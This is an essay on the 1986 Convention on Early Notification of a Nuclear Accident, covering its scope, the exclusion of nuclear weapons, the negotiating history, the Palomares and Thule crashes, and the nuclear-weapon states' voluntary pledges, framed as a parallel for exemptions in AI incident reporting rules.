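# Military nuclear facilities and the international duty to notify accidents, and what the exception means for AI incident reporting

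## What the 1986 convention requires and what it leaves to choice

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to warn one another of certain nuclear accidents whose radioactivity may cross a border. They must notify the states at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which passes the warnings on. The duty covers only listed facilities and activities. Nuclear weapons are not listed, so a state whose warhead burns or leaks may choose whether to tell its neighbours, although China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged in 1986 to give notice voluntarily. Lawyers and governments disagree about how far the convention covers other military facilities, such as naval reactors and plants that make weapons material. Governments face a similar question as they write rules for reporting AI incidents, meaning events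 in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm or acts outside its operators' control. They have to decide whether to exempt military and intelligence users.

### Origin and membership

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after instruments in Sweden had detected the fallout. Radioactivity reached many states, including some that did not border the Soviet Union, as the lawyer Berthold Moser recalled in an article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (1989). A few European neighbours already had bilateral agreements to warn each other. The IAEA had also issued non-binding guidelines on reportable events and emergency assistance in 1983 and 1984, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2017), the online version of a reprint of the treaty. The IAEA's *Measures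 to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) recounts that on 21 May the agency's Board of Governors decided to convene government experts to draft a convention. Experts from 62 states and ten international organisations met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference, in which all its member states sit, adopted the convention on 26 September. According to the IAEA's record, one delegate said at that session that states had not agreed unanimously on the scope of the draft and had accepted it as a compromise. The convention entered into force on 27 October, thirty days after Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had consented to it.

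The convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Four are international organisations: the European Atomic Energy Community, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. Eight of the nine states that have nuclear weapons are also parties. *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, gives the dates they joined. The Soviet Union ratified in December 1986, China in September 1987, India in January 1988 and the United States in September 1988. France, Israel (which does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons) and Pakistan joined in 1989, and the United Kingdom in February 1990.

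North Korea, the ninth, signed on 29 September 1986 and declared that it would apply the convention provisionally "in view of the urgency of the question of nuclear safety", according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1989), a circular of such declarations. It has never ratified the convention, but Article 13 allows a state to apply it provisionally before joining.

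### The six kinds of facility and activity

The duty depends first on where the radioactivity comes from. In the official text, the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), Article 1(2) has six entries:

- "any nuclear reactor wherever located";
- any facility of the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of plants that turn uranium into reactor fuel and process the fuel after use;
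- any facility that manages radioactive waste;
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuel or radioactive waste;
- the making, use, storage, disposal and transport of radioisotopes (radioactive forms of chemical elements) for farming, industry, medicine and related research;
- the use of radioisotopes to generate power in space objects, as in satellites that run on the heat of decaying plutonium.

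The convention covers much more than power stations. Moser reads it as including fixed and mobile reactors, whether they produce electricity, heat or research results, and takes transport to mean carriage by road, rail, water or air. The entry on radioisotopes specifies their purposes as farming, industry, medicine and research, but the entries on reactors, fuel plants and waste facilities do not mention purpose.

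Under Article 1(1), a state must give notice of accidents involving its own facilities and activities or those of any person or company under its jurisdiction or control. For ships and aircraft, Moser assigned this duty to the state that owns them or, if they are privately owned, the state that registers them. For satellites, the duty falls on the state that launches them.

### The three conditions

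An accident at a listed facility triggers the duty only if it meets three conditions in Article 1(1). The accident must have released radioactive material or be likely to do so. The release must have crossed an international border, or be one that may. And it must be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The condition about release lets the duty begin before any harm occurs. Moser observed that an accident ordinarily implies damage already done, whereas here probable damage is enough. If a reactor loses its cooling and its operators expect the core to melt within hours, the state cannot wait for a release before notifying. A remote chance of a release does not trigger the duty, however, because the English text uses "likely" and the equally authentic French text uses "probablement".

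The convention uses "likely" for an expected release but only "may" for its crossing a border. It is enough that the wind might carry the release abroad; the state does not need a forecast showing that it will. But an accident whose effects will certainly stay within the country falls outside the duty, however many people it injures there. Italy objected to this when it signed, in a declaration reproduced in the IAEA circular. It called the clauses of Article 1 unsatisfactory and argued that states should give notice of every accident, including those with purely domestic consequences.

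The condition about significance is the loosest of the three, because no article defines "radiological safety significance". The convention sets no threshold for radiation dose, quantity of material or distance from the border, and it refers to no outside scale. The state where the accident happened judges significance first, since it usually has the only measurements from the site in the first hours. Under Article 4, the IAEA relays the information it receives, but the convention gives it no power to rule that a state should have reported an accident and did not.

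Leaving out a fixed dose has an advantage. If there were one, a government would have a reason to keep measuring until it knew whether the release had passed the limit, and the warning would lose much of its value in the meantime. Read in good faith, "may result" and "could be" set a low threshold, because they require notification whenever a release might cross a border and might be significant for another state. The wording is much less effective against a government that would rather keep quiet, because it can say that it judged the risk to its neighbours insignificant, and they have no agreed figure with which to challenge that judgment.

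A neighbour that disagrees can invoke Article 11, which requires the two states to consult first. If they have not settled the matter within a year, either may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out of those procedures, as Article 11(3) allows. Most of the nuclear-armed parties have opted out. Verdragenbank records opt-outs by China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, and none by the United Kingdom. Where a court could hear the case, its judgment would come far too late to serve as a warning, though it could settle what the threshold means for the next accident.

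### Whom the state must tell

Once an accident meets all these tests (an "Article 1 accident"), Article 2 imposes two duties. The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, every state that is or may be physically affected. This first message reports the accident, its nature, its time and, "where appropriate", its exact location. The state must then "promptly" supply any information it has that would help the others limit the radiological consequences, under the headings in Article 5. The convention sets no deadline in hours for either duty, but Article 7 requires each party to name a contact point that can send and receive messages at any time of day.

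More states hear about the accident than the notifying state has to inform. Under Article 4, the IAEA must inform all parties to the convention, all its own member states, any other state that may be affected, and the relevant international organisations. Parties and member states therefore learn even of accidents that pose no danger to them. Articles 2 and 4 also cover affected states that never joined the convention, but only an affected party can ask the notifying state for consultations and further details under Article 6.

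The convention has no penalty for a state that fails to notify and no inspection system to detect the failure. It also does not require a government to tell its own public anything.

### Article 3 and the missing weapons

Under Article 3, parties "may notify" in the event of nuclear accidents other than those in Article 1, to minimise radiological consequences, whereas Article 2 uses "shall". An accident can fall under Article 3 for two reasons. It may involve a listed facility but fail one of the three conditions, like a fire at a waste store whose smoke will not reach the border. Or its source may not be on the list, in which case notice is voluntary even if the fallout lands on another country.

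Nuclear weapons are the most important source missing from the convention's list. They are not reactors, fuel-cycle plants or waste facilities, and the entries on transport and radioisotopes don't describe them. The list also omits weapon tests. Moser named accidents with nuclear weapons and during weapon tests as the particular cases in which Article 3 leaves notification to each state's discretion.

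The exception therefore works by omission. The convention has no clause excluding armed forces or national defence from its scope, though such clauses are common in treaties. The words "military", "armed forces", "defence", "weapon" and "civilian" appear nowhere in its preamble or seventeen articles.

A voluntary notice under Article 3 also triggers far fewer obligations than a mandatory one under Article 2. The IAEA's duty to inform other states applies only to notifications received under Article 2, and the rules on required contents in Article 5 and consultations in Article 6 apply only to information that a state provides under Article 2. Article 3 does not even name a recipient, so a state could telephone one neighbour, give no details and leave out the IAEA, and it would have done everything the article provides for. It is free to do more, and Moser pointed out that a state can supply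 further information even though Article 3 does not mention it.

The following cases, all hypothetical, show where the line falls.

| Event | Source on the list? | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor near a frontier loses cooling and a dangerous release is likely | Yes | Mandatory |
| A train carrying spent reactor fuel burns and hazardous smoke may drift abroad | Yes | Mandatory |
| A hospital's radiation source breaks open far from any frontier | Yes, but nothing will cross a border | Voluntary |
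| A warhead burns in its store and plutonium drifts into the next country | No | Voluntary |
| An underground weapon test goes wrong and vents radioactive gas across a frontier | No | Voluntary |
| The reactor of a naval submarine leaks off a foreign coast | Disputed | Disputed |

The last row is in doubt because many summaries describe the convention as applying only to civilian facilities, although its wording does not say so. The setting gives this reading some support, since the preamble refers to the safe development and use of nuclear energy, and the IAEA, which hosted the negotiations, deals with peaceful uses. But only three years after the convention was adopted, Moser wrote that whether the use of nuclear energy is civil or military is "immaterial" to its application. In his view, a facility listed in Article 1 is covered even when a navy or a weapons programme runs it, and the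 duty excludes only what the list leaves out, above all the weapons and their testing. The two readings therefore differ on military reactors, fuel plants and waste stores. Under both, a state may notify accidents involving the weapons themselves but does not have to.

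## The case for a duty that covers military accidents

Many governments that adopted the convention disliked that it left out nuclear weapons. At the special session of September 1986, more than two dozen delegations regretted the omission or asked for a duty covering every kind of nuclear accident. They included American allies such as Spain, Turkey and the Netherlands, neutral Ireland and Switzerland, and communist Cuba. Mexico's delegate said the great majority of countries present would have preferred a convention covering all kinds of nuclear installation, according to the IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1987).

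The experts who drafted the convention considered broader wording. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1987), Iran's delegate described two alternatives to the list in Article 1. Iran had proposed a text that named nuclear weapons and weapon tests. It had also joined Argentina, France, Greece, India, Japan and Spain in proposing a text with no list. This joint draft covered any nuclear accident or radiological emergency on a state's territory, or in any activity under its jurisdiction or control, if the release might cross a border and matter for safety elsewhere. That wording would have covered weapons without naming them. By Iran's account, only the United States and the Soviet Union opposed the joint draft, and the Soviet Union later changed its position.

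Iran was a bitter opponent of the United States and had reason to present it as isolated. But Argentina's delegate also blamed the refusal of certain nuclear-weapon states, and said that Article 3 was a last-minute compromise. If Iran's list of sponsors is right, France's name on it matters most, because it would mean that at least one nuclear-weapon state was willing to support a duty that covered its own weapons.

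Most of the critics accepted the compromise as a first step. Spain wanted every regular session of the IAEA's General Conference to review the convention, and Egypt suggested a review conference after three or four years. Jordan went further and asked the session to turn voluntary notice into a binding commitment for all states, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1987). States have never amended the convention to make that change.

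### Equal harm from any source

India made the best-known statement of the case on 24 September 1986. Its delegate was Raja Ramanna, a physicist who had led the work on India's 1974 nuclear test. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987), he saw "no real difference" between an accident with nuclear weapons and one at a peaceful facility. Ramanna attributed the omission of weapons accidents to the defence services of countries he did not name, and said the resulting compromise had "congenital flaws".

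India repeated the argument in more detail when it ratified the convention in January 1988. Its declaration appears in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and Convention on Assistance* (1997), a collection of such statements. India wanted the duty to cover any nuclear facility, vessel, aircraft or spacecraft, peaceful or military, as well as nuclear weapons and weapon tests. It argued that significant effects across a border would be "equally damaging" whatever their source. India still joined, citing assurances from the five nuclear-weapon states.

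Other governments made the same argument. Turkey's delegate said that the radioactive consequences of weapon accidents would not differ from those of other accidents. Nigeria's said that radioactivity could be equally devastating whether its source was civilian or military, according to the IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Third Plenary Meeting* (1986). Mauritius did not complain about weapons at the special session, but when it joined the convention in August 1992, it regretted that the convention left out emergencies arising from military activities with nuclear weapons. It declared that the possible effects across a border would be "equally injurious".

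Italy's separate objection was to the border condition. In the drafting group, Italy had refused to join the consensus and had asked for a duty to report any accident whose release created an emergency outside the facility. This would have widened the duty for civil power stations and had nothing to do with weapons.

Saudi Arabia combined the two complaints in its declaration of November 1989. It called for notice of all accidents, civil or military, including those confined to one country, and it expressly included weapons and weapon tests. It argued that effects across a border may harm everyone without distinction. That argument justifies covering weapons, but not a duty to report purely domestic accidents.

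The equal-harm argument is based on the convention's own concern with effects on other states. A farmer whose field is contaminated with plutonium needs the same warning whether the plutonium came from a fuel plant or a warhead. If the convention's purpose is to let neighbours protect themselves, leaving some sources off its list must be justified on other grounds.

The argument is weaker as a claim that weapon accidents are typically as harmful as reactor accidents. The core of a large power reactor holds tonnes of fuel, including iodine and caesium that a fire can send thousands of kilometres. A warhead holds kilograms of plutonium, and most of it will settle nearby if the weapon burns without a nuclear explosion. Later in the same speech, Ramanna mixed accidents with explosions by calling weapon explosions far more dangerous than reactor accidents. That is true of bombs used or tested,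 but it is little evidence of the harm from a fire in a weapons store.

Still, the smaller scale of weapon accidents is a poor reason for leaving them out. If the list had included weapons, a state would have had to report only the few weapon accidents that met the criteria that apply to other accidents.

Australia's delegate put the argument in legal terms, relying on Principle 21 of the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, under which states must ensure that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. Australia regarded this as customary law, which binds states through general practice without any treaty. It concluded that states already had to notify and consult those whom a release was likely to affect, and that Article 3 did not reduce that obligation. On this view, a state whose burning warhead endangered a neighbour would have to warn that neighbour, even though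 the convention says only that the state "may" do so. Few other delegations spoke as if such a rule existed. Spain's delegate said that before the convention, states had no obligation to notify nuclear accidents, and Peru's complained that Article 3 was not legally binding.

### Palomares and Thule

Supporters of a wider duty could point to two crashes of American bombers in which weapons had contaminated another country's territory.

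On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with the tanker aircraft refuelling it above the coast of south-eastern Spain. Three of the bombs fell on land around the village of Palomares and one fell into the sea. The conventional explosive in two of them went off on impact and scattered plutonium over about two square kilometres, but there was no nuclear explosion. American forces shipped some 1,400 tonnes of contaminated soil and plants to the United States. Decades later, fences still closed off part of the land.

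The United States told the Spanish government of the crash the same day, but the US Air Force did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons. The US government did not publicly acknowledge until early March that one bomb was still missing. The US Navy recovered it from the seabed in April.

On 21 January 1968 another B-52 caught fire near the American air base at Thule in Greenland, part of the Danish kingdom. The crew bailed out and the aircraft crashed onto the sea ice about 12 kilometres from the base. The conventional explosive in all four of its nuclear bombs detonated, and plutonium spread across the ice with the burning fuel. Workers spent months removing contaminated ice and snow, but some of the plutonium sank to the seabed. The Danish government knew of the crash within about a day. The Pentagon announced it on 22 January and said that the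 aircraft had carried nuclear weapons.

These accidents support the claim that a weapon can cause lasting radioactive contamination in a country that does not own it, even without a nuclear explosion. They also show why a country that hosts foreign forces might want a guarantee that it will be notified. Spain's delegate told the 1986 session that his country had been among the first to call for notice of all nuclear accidents, including those with weapons, although he did not mention Palomares. The Philippines, where the United States then had large air and naval bases, also wanted weapons included, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987). Denmark's delegate welcomed the convention's coverage of almost all types of nuclear plant but did not mention weapons or Thule.

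The record of who knew about the accidents supports the case much less strongly. Spain and Denmark were American partners with American forces on their soil, and both governments learned of the accidents within about a day without any treaty requiring it. The United States could hardly have hidden either crash from them, since it needed their consent to search the fields and clear the ice. The plutonium did not threaten any third country that had been left without warning. A duty to notify would have brought in the IAEA and the states it informs, but it would have done little more to protect people near the crashes, and it would not have given the residents of Palomares a right to information.

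It is also unclear whether adding weapons to the list would have covered these crashes. At Palomares and Thule, the bombs crossed the border intact and released their plutonium afterwards, inside the country that suffered the damage. A lawyer could argue that such a release does not meet the border condition in Article 1. Iran's draft avoided this problem because its only condition was that the transfer of radioactive material could be significant for other states.

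By 1986, accidents like the two bomber crashes had also become less likely, because the United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on routine airborne alert after Thule. The stronger example for a mandatory duty is a hypothetical one in which a warhead burns in a storage site near the border with an unfriendly neighbour. The owner would not need the neighbour's help and would have a motive to keep quiet. Neither crash shows what a government would do in that position.

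### Unequal treatment of states

India's first criticism in 1988 was that the convention had "serious and inherent defects" because it differentiated between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. India had long made the same objection to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire such weapons. Ramanna told the 1986 session that he hoped countries would do away with the distinction.

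The Early Notification Convention applies the same rules to all its parties, but it favours states with nuclear weapons because it leaves those weapons out. A country with both power stations and warheads need not report accidents involving the warheads, so neighbours with only power stations have a broader duty to warn it than it has to warn them. Ireland's delegate said that the inability of some nuclear-weapon states to accept a mandatory duty had marred the convention, and Peru's looked forward to later agreements that would deal equally with all nuclear accidents and weapon tests.

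This argument holds even if weapon accidents turn out to be rare and local, because it concerns who carries the obligation. Mexico's delegate added that no national safety measure should justify endangering third parties. People in neighbouring countries have no say over a state's arsenal and may gain nothing from it, yet the exception leaves them with part of the risk and no right to a warning.

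A nuclear-weapon state could answer that most of the governments asking for a wider duty had no nuclear weapons and would have given up nothing by accepting it. That is a fair point about their motives, but it does not remove the inequality. It also applies poorly to India, which had already tested a nuclear device and openly tested weapons in 1998, so a duty covering every weapon would have come to bind India too.

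### Secrecy as a reason for a duty

A duty to report can be more valuable at military sites than at civil ones because military sites are more secret. A civil power station usually has a regulator, and often international inspectors and a local press, so neighbours have several ways to learn that something has gone wrong. Neighbours of a weapons store may find out only if the government tells them.

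No delegation made this argument in full, but several made parts of it. Jordan's delegate said that peaceful facilities have safety features and precautions that make their accidents easier to control, whereas an accident at a military facility might be impossible to control. He called the omission of military facilities a major and very dangerous weakness. Other delegations did not accept that Article 1 omitted all of them. Iran's delegate dismissed the protection of military secrets as an American pretext.

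Nigeria was thinking of South Africa, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had refused to open all its nuclear plants to IAEA inspection. Nigeria's delegate doubted that South Africa would join the new convention or report an accident even to the IAEA. South Africa did join, in August 1987, but it was then secretly building nuclear bombs, as its government disclosed in 1993. An accident with one of those bombs would have fallen outside Article 1, so the convention would not have required South Africa to warn its neighbours. South Africa was also not among the five states that had promised to give notice voluntarily.

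But secrecy also makes a duty easier to break. A government that can conceal a weapons programme may be able to conceal a fire in it. For that reason, Nigeria asked for radiation monitors, so that South Africa's neighbours would not have to rely on its government to report an accident. The request led to Article 8. Under that article, the IAEA helps certain states without nuclear activities look into setting up a monitoring system if they border a country that has a nuclear programme but is not a party to the convention.

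France's delegate was more confident that accidents would be discovered. He told the session that secrecy was the worst policy and was also ineffective, because detection systems were becoming more accurate. Chernobyl supported his point, but plutonium is harder to detect from a distance than the fallout of a reactor fire because it gives off little penetrating radiation. A neighbour might find it only after people had breathed it in. A duty to notify would still have some use then, because the neighbour could accuse the other government of breaking the law, whereas under Article 3 it can complain only that the government chose not to tell it.

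## The case for leaving weapons accidents to voluntary notice

The United States gave the fullest defence of leaving nuclear weapons out of the convention. Until the last day of the talks, its expert had orders to keep them out altogether. But he also told the drafting group several times that the American government would voluntarily report any accident that might affect another country, including accidents with nuclear weapons. Supporters of the exception therefore opposed a legal duty to report weapons accidents, but they did not argue that neighbouring countries should go without a warning.

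### How the experts settled on Article 3

An annex to the experts' report, which the IAEA sent to the special session with the draft convention, reproduces the rival proposals on scope. It confirms what Iran's delegate said in September, that France was among the seven sponsors of the text that would have covered every accident. On 15 August, the last day of the talks, France's expert repeated that his government would have preferred to include all nuclear accidents, whatever their origin.

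Other nuclear-weapon states shared France's position. Australia's expert recalled that three of the five had favoured the broadest possible coverage when the talks began, and China's said that he had favoured it throughout. Iran's expert blamed "two countries" for blocking both the text that named weapons and the one that covered them without naming them. He did not identify the two in August, but Iran's delegate named them in September as the United States and the Soviet Union. If the delegate was right, the third supporter of broad coverage was Britain, and the exception was the work of two governments that together owned well over nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads.

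When the broad text failed, its supporters tried weaker wording. On 13 August Mexico's expert proposed a paragraph on accidents outside the list, under which states would agree "not to act in a manner contrary to the objectives and purposes" of the convention. India, France, Turkey and several others backed it. The paragraph did not expressly require states to notify, but a government that hid a dangerous weapons accident from its neighbours would have struggled to justify its silence under a treaty on early warning. The group did not adopt it. On 14 August Spain's expert proposed that the convention should also apply to any other accident that a state chose to notify, which left the decision to the nuclear powers.

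That evening the working group on scope reported that it still had no agreement. The next morning several experts, including Iran's, asked the chairman of the talks, the Dutch ambassador L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, to try once more. He consulted the most active experts and the nuclear-weapon states and returned with the single sentence that became Article 3.

The American expert said that until the previous day his instructions had been to oppose any inclusion of weapons activities, "whether implicit or explicit". His government had now authorised him to accept a provision recognising that states might give notice of other accidents. He called this a major concession, but legally it conceded very little, because governments do not need a treaty's permission to warn their neighbours. Article 3 mattered more politically, because it gave the nuclear-weapon states a provision to which they could attach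 their promises. Van Gorkom immediately asked them to confirm those promises at the special session in September.

### The reasons that governments gave in 1986

The American expert argued that accidents with nuclear weapons, and the radiation hazards of testing them, did not threaten public health enough to justify the convention's detailed undertakings. He wanted the convention to focus on reactors and fuel-cycle plants, which posed the greatest risk.

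Besides the claim that weapon accidents are small, the case for voluntary notice rests on what a mandatory notice requires afterwards. The state must also send updates and answer questions from affected parties. Those obligations make less sense for a burning warhead, which will usually have released most of its plutonium within hours, than for a reactor that may leak for days while its neighbours decide whether to shelter people or withdraw milk from sale. After a warhead fire, a brief voluntary warning might give neighbours nearly all the information they could use.

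When others told the group that foolproof precautions made weapon accidents most unlikely, India's expert replied that the nuclear-weapon states therefore had no reason to refuse a duty to notify, since they would have virtually nothing to report. His reply rebuts an argument based on low risk alone. But it assumes that a duty has no drawbacks until an accident happens, and the Americans also objected that it would harm national security.

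The American expert was much vaguer about security. In his closing statement he referred to reasons he had outlined earlier, without repeating them. France's expert declared that, in the spirit of the convention, each state implicitly reserved the right to withhold information that might endanger its national security. Van Gorkom accepted a similar limit in his summing-up, when he said he hoped the nuclear-weapon states would notify accidents voluntarily, subject only to the constraints of national security. Italy's expert, who was unhappy with the convention's scope for other reasons, complained of "hypothetical and undefined national interests". India's expert said that nobody wanted to breach anyone's security, and that other countries needed only immediate notice so that they could protect their people.

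The argument that leaving out weapons saved time was easier to accept. According to the American expert, the United States had proposed a convention in 1981, but other countries were not ready for one until Chernobyl. Governments then had a text within four weeks. The IAEA's record of the September session shows that China's delegate, Jiang Xinxiong, called this speed unprecedented in the drafting of international conventions. A longer fight over weapons could have used up the political will that the accident had created. The United States and the Soviet Union also had more than a third of the world's power reactors, so a convention without them would have left out many of the plants that most worried neighbouring countries. Even Raja Ramanna, who sharply criticised the omission of weapons, said countries had accepted it so that holding out for the best convention would not prevent a good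 one.

Governments accepted the exception in 1986 because they wanted a quick agreement. That is a poor reason to keep it decades later, when no emergency prevents them from negotiating an amendment. Anyone defending the exception today has to argue that secrecy justifies it, or that the voluntary pledges already achieve most of what a duty would.

### Secrecy about where weapons are

The negotiators referred to national security in general terms. A more detailed case for voluntary notice has to come from the policies of the nuclear-weapon states, and the American policy is the best documented.

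American officials normally refuse to confirm or deny that a nuclear weapon is at any particular place, a policy older than the convention. In an account of accidents with American weapons, the Defense Nuclear Agency (1986), a Pentagon body, explained that the location of a nuclear weapon is classified defence information. After an accident, officials might disclose a weapon's presence, depending on the possible effect on the public.

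According to a later US Department of Defense instruction, the policy is meant "to deny militarily useful information to potential or actual enemies", to make deterrence more effective and to protect the weapons, especially from sabotage and terrorism. Under another edition of the instruction, officials must give the standard answer even when people think they know where the weapons are. This protects the other sites, though it sounds absurd in a single case. If officials denied the presence of weapons wherever there were none, their refusal to comment elsewhere would show where the weapons were.

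A legal duty to report weapon accidents would weaken this policy. A notice would confirm that a weapon had been at the place of the accident, and the absence of a notice would also reveal information. If a bomber crashed near a border and its government were legally required to report any release that might cross it, a neighbour that received no notice could infer that the aircraft carried no nuclear weapon or that none of its weapons had leaked. Under Article 3, the neighbour could infer much less, because the government might have chosen not to report the accident.

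If notice were mandatory, a neighbouring party that detected plutonium could also allege a breach and ask for consultations under Article 11. The government that owned the weapons would find it hard to defend itself without discussing where they had been.

In 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer because the US government, following this policy, would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. In August 1986, as the experts in Vienna were finishing their work, the United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand. A government willing to lose an ally over the policy was unlikely to accept a treaty that could require it to break it.

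The site of an accident also needs protection, because a damaged weapon may lie in the open or under water, as one of the Palomares bombs did, before troops can guard it or divers can recover it. Under Article 5, a notifying state must give the exact location where appropriate, along with the established or assumed cause and, as far as practicable and appropriate, the quantity, composition and physical and chemical form of the release. These facts help neighbours forecast the danger from a reactor accident, but after a weapons accident they could help a thief find the warhead or a rival's scientists study its materials. The IAEA would have to tell every party about the accident, and any party could ask it for the details, so an American notice in 1986 would have reached the Soviet Union.

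The secrecy argument is stronger against these detailed reports than against the short warning that India's expert had in mind, especially once radioactive material is about to cross a border and foreign instruments may detect it. American policy already makes exceptions to secrecy for accidents. Under the first of the Department of Defense texts, officials must confirm whether weapons were present after an accident on American territory when public safety requires it or when confirmation would reduce widespread alarm. For accidents abroad, an older Department of Defense directive said only that officials "may" do so for the same reasons. The United States accepted a duty towards its own public but kept its discretion towards other countries, much as it did under Article 3. If disclosure is tolerable after a crash in Texas, it is hard to see why secrecy should always prevent it after a crash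 near a foreign border.

There is also some evidence that the policy can outlast the need for it. *The Neither Confirm Nor Deny Policy* (2006) describes a US Navy instruction of February 2006 that required sailors to keep silent about nuclear weapons on their ships. Yet the US government had announced in 1992 that its surface fleet, attack submarines and naval aircraft no longer carried tactical nuclear weapons. A defender could answer that the policy works only if officials never make exceptions, but that would justify silence about almost anything, including ships that the government has already said carry no nuclear weapons.

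### Whether a pledge is nearly as good as a duty

The convention has no inspectors and no penalties, so a mandatory duty to report weapons accidents would depend on goodwill much as a voluntary pledge does. A government determined to hide an accident could ignore either. On this view, the pledges provide most of the warnings that a duty would, because governments that want to warn their neighbours will do so without one. The pledges also let the nuclear-weapon states keep their secrets and stay in the convention.

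In 1986, several critics of the exception accepted the nuclear-weapon states' pledges about accidents outside the duty to notify as good enough. Spain's expert had repeatedly said that his country would not join the convention unless the group accepted its proposals on scope, but he gave way because of these pledges, in what he called a maximum concession. Indonesia's expert supported Article 3 for the same reason. Egypt, when it ratified the convention in 1988, and Sri Lanka, when it joined in 1991, declared that they understood its scope in the light of the five pledges, according to the IAEA's collection of declarations. The pledges therefore helped states agree on a text and helped widen the convention's membership.

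The argument overlooks governments that are neither eager to warn nor determined to conceal. Most officials facing an embarrassing accident are probably in this position. If the law requires a notice, the officer on duty can send it under standing orders, but if notice is voluntary, someone more senior may want to weigh the diplomatic damage first, delaying the warning to neighbouring countries by hours. A government can avoid much of this delay by giving its forces firm orders to honour its pledge to notify, but the convention does not require it to.

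The pledge argument also conflicts with the argument from secrecy. If everyone trusted a state to report every weapon accident that endangered its neighbours, other governments could learn as much from its silence after a crash as they could if the law required notice. A voluntary pledge protects secrecy better than a legal duty only if other governments suspect that the state might break it. The exception's defenders therefore cannot claim the full benefit of both reliable pledges and continued uncertainty.

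Finally, only five states made the promise. The declarations by India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan in the same collection contain nothing similar.

### The five pledges compared

All five states gave their pledges on 24 September 1986, the first day of the special session. The IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987) covers the Soviet, British and American speeches, and China and France spoke that afternoon. The records summarise the speeches, so the wording in the table may differ slightly from what the speakers said.

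| State and speaker | Date | Wording in the record | Accidents covered | Who will be told | Later put in writing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Jiang Xinxiong, head of delegation | 24 September 1986 | "other nuclear accidents which might have transboundary radiological effects" | Any outside Article 1 with possible cross-border effects | Not stated | Yes, in a note of 24 November 1986 |
| France: Alain Madelin, industry minister | 24 September 1986 | "appropriate information on nuclear accidents likely to have significant transboundary effects" | Those outside Article 1 with likely and significant cross-border effects, subject to national security | Not stated | No such declaration at signature or approval |
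| Soviet Union: Boris Shcherbina, deputy prime minister | 24 September 1986 | "prepared to notify all nuclear accidents" | All that create a danger of a cross-border release | Not stated | In part, in a government statement of 29 September 1986 |
| United Kingdom: Peter Walker, energy secretary | 24 September 1986 | "in the event of an accident occurring at its military installations" | Those at military installations that may affect other states | The IAEA and states liable to be affected | Yes, at signature in 1986 and ratification in 1990 |
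| United States: John Herrington, energy secretary | 24 September 1986 | "any other nuclear accident which had, or might have, transboundary radiological effects" | Any outside Article 1 with actual or possible cross-border effects | Not stated for these accidents | No such declaration at signature or ratification |

The five states' pledges are not limited to the sources of accidents that the convention covers. Like the convention, however, they do not extend to accidents whose effects would stay within a state's own borders.

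None of the five mentioned nuclear weapons in the pledge itself, either. Their experts had been more explicit on 15 August. The Chinese and British experts spoke of accidents with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet expert added nuclear explosions. The American expert promised notice of "all accidents" with cross-border effects during a discussion of weapons. Read together with those statements, the September speeches clearly cover warheads, but less clearly cover weapon tests. A test that goes wrong and vents gas across a border is an accident in the ordinary sense, but a government could say that fallout from a test that went as planned is not an accident.

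The British government broadened its pledge when it put it in writing. Walker had spoken of accidents at military installations, which might not cover a bomber crash or a fire on a road convoy. Two days later, on signing the convention, Britain declared that it would "in practice" notify the IAEA and affected states of accidents to military facilities "or equipment" that had, or might have, the consequences described in Article 1. It repeated the declaration on ratifying in February 1990. None of the other four states attached its promise to the convention in this way or said who would receive notice of these accidents.

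In a diplomatic note to the IAEA's Director General, the Resident Representative of China to the IAEA (1986) affirmed that China "will notify on a voluntary basis" other nuclear accidents that might have radiological effects across a border. The note cited Jiang's speech and added no conditions, but it did not say whom China would tell.

The Soviet position is harder to classify. In its *Statement Issued by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1986), dated 29 September, the Soviet Government welcomed the recognition in Vienna of the need to notify all nuclear accidents, "including those involving nuclear weapons and nuclear testing". The statement is more explicit about weapons than any of the five speeches, but it describes a need that states had recognised and does not repeat the Soviet Union's own promise to give notice.

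France gave the most guarded pledge. Madelin offered "appropriate" information about accidents with "significant" effects, subject to the conditions in the French expert's statement of 15 August. The only condition on disclosure in that statement was the right to withhold information that might endanger national security. France also supported a duty covering every accident, but its expert considered this right implicit in the convention, so France could have accepted the wider duty and still expected to withhold such information.

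The IAEA's collection of declarations, which runs to the end of 1996, shows no withdrawal or narrowing of a pledge by any of the five. Only Britain restated its pledge there when it consented to the convention. The other four used their declarations to opt out of the procedures for settling disputes. Russia took over the Soviet Union's membership in December 1991, and its entry contains the Soviet opt-out but no pledge about weapons. This proves little about Russian policy, because the Soviet Union had never lodged its pledge as a declaration. Neither had China, France or the United States, so any of these governments could abandon its pledge without having to withdraw a declaration.

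## Whether the duty already covers military reactors and fuel plants

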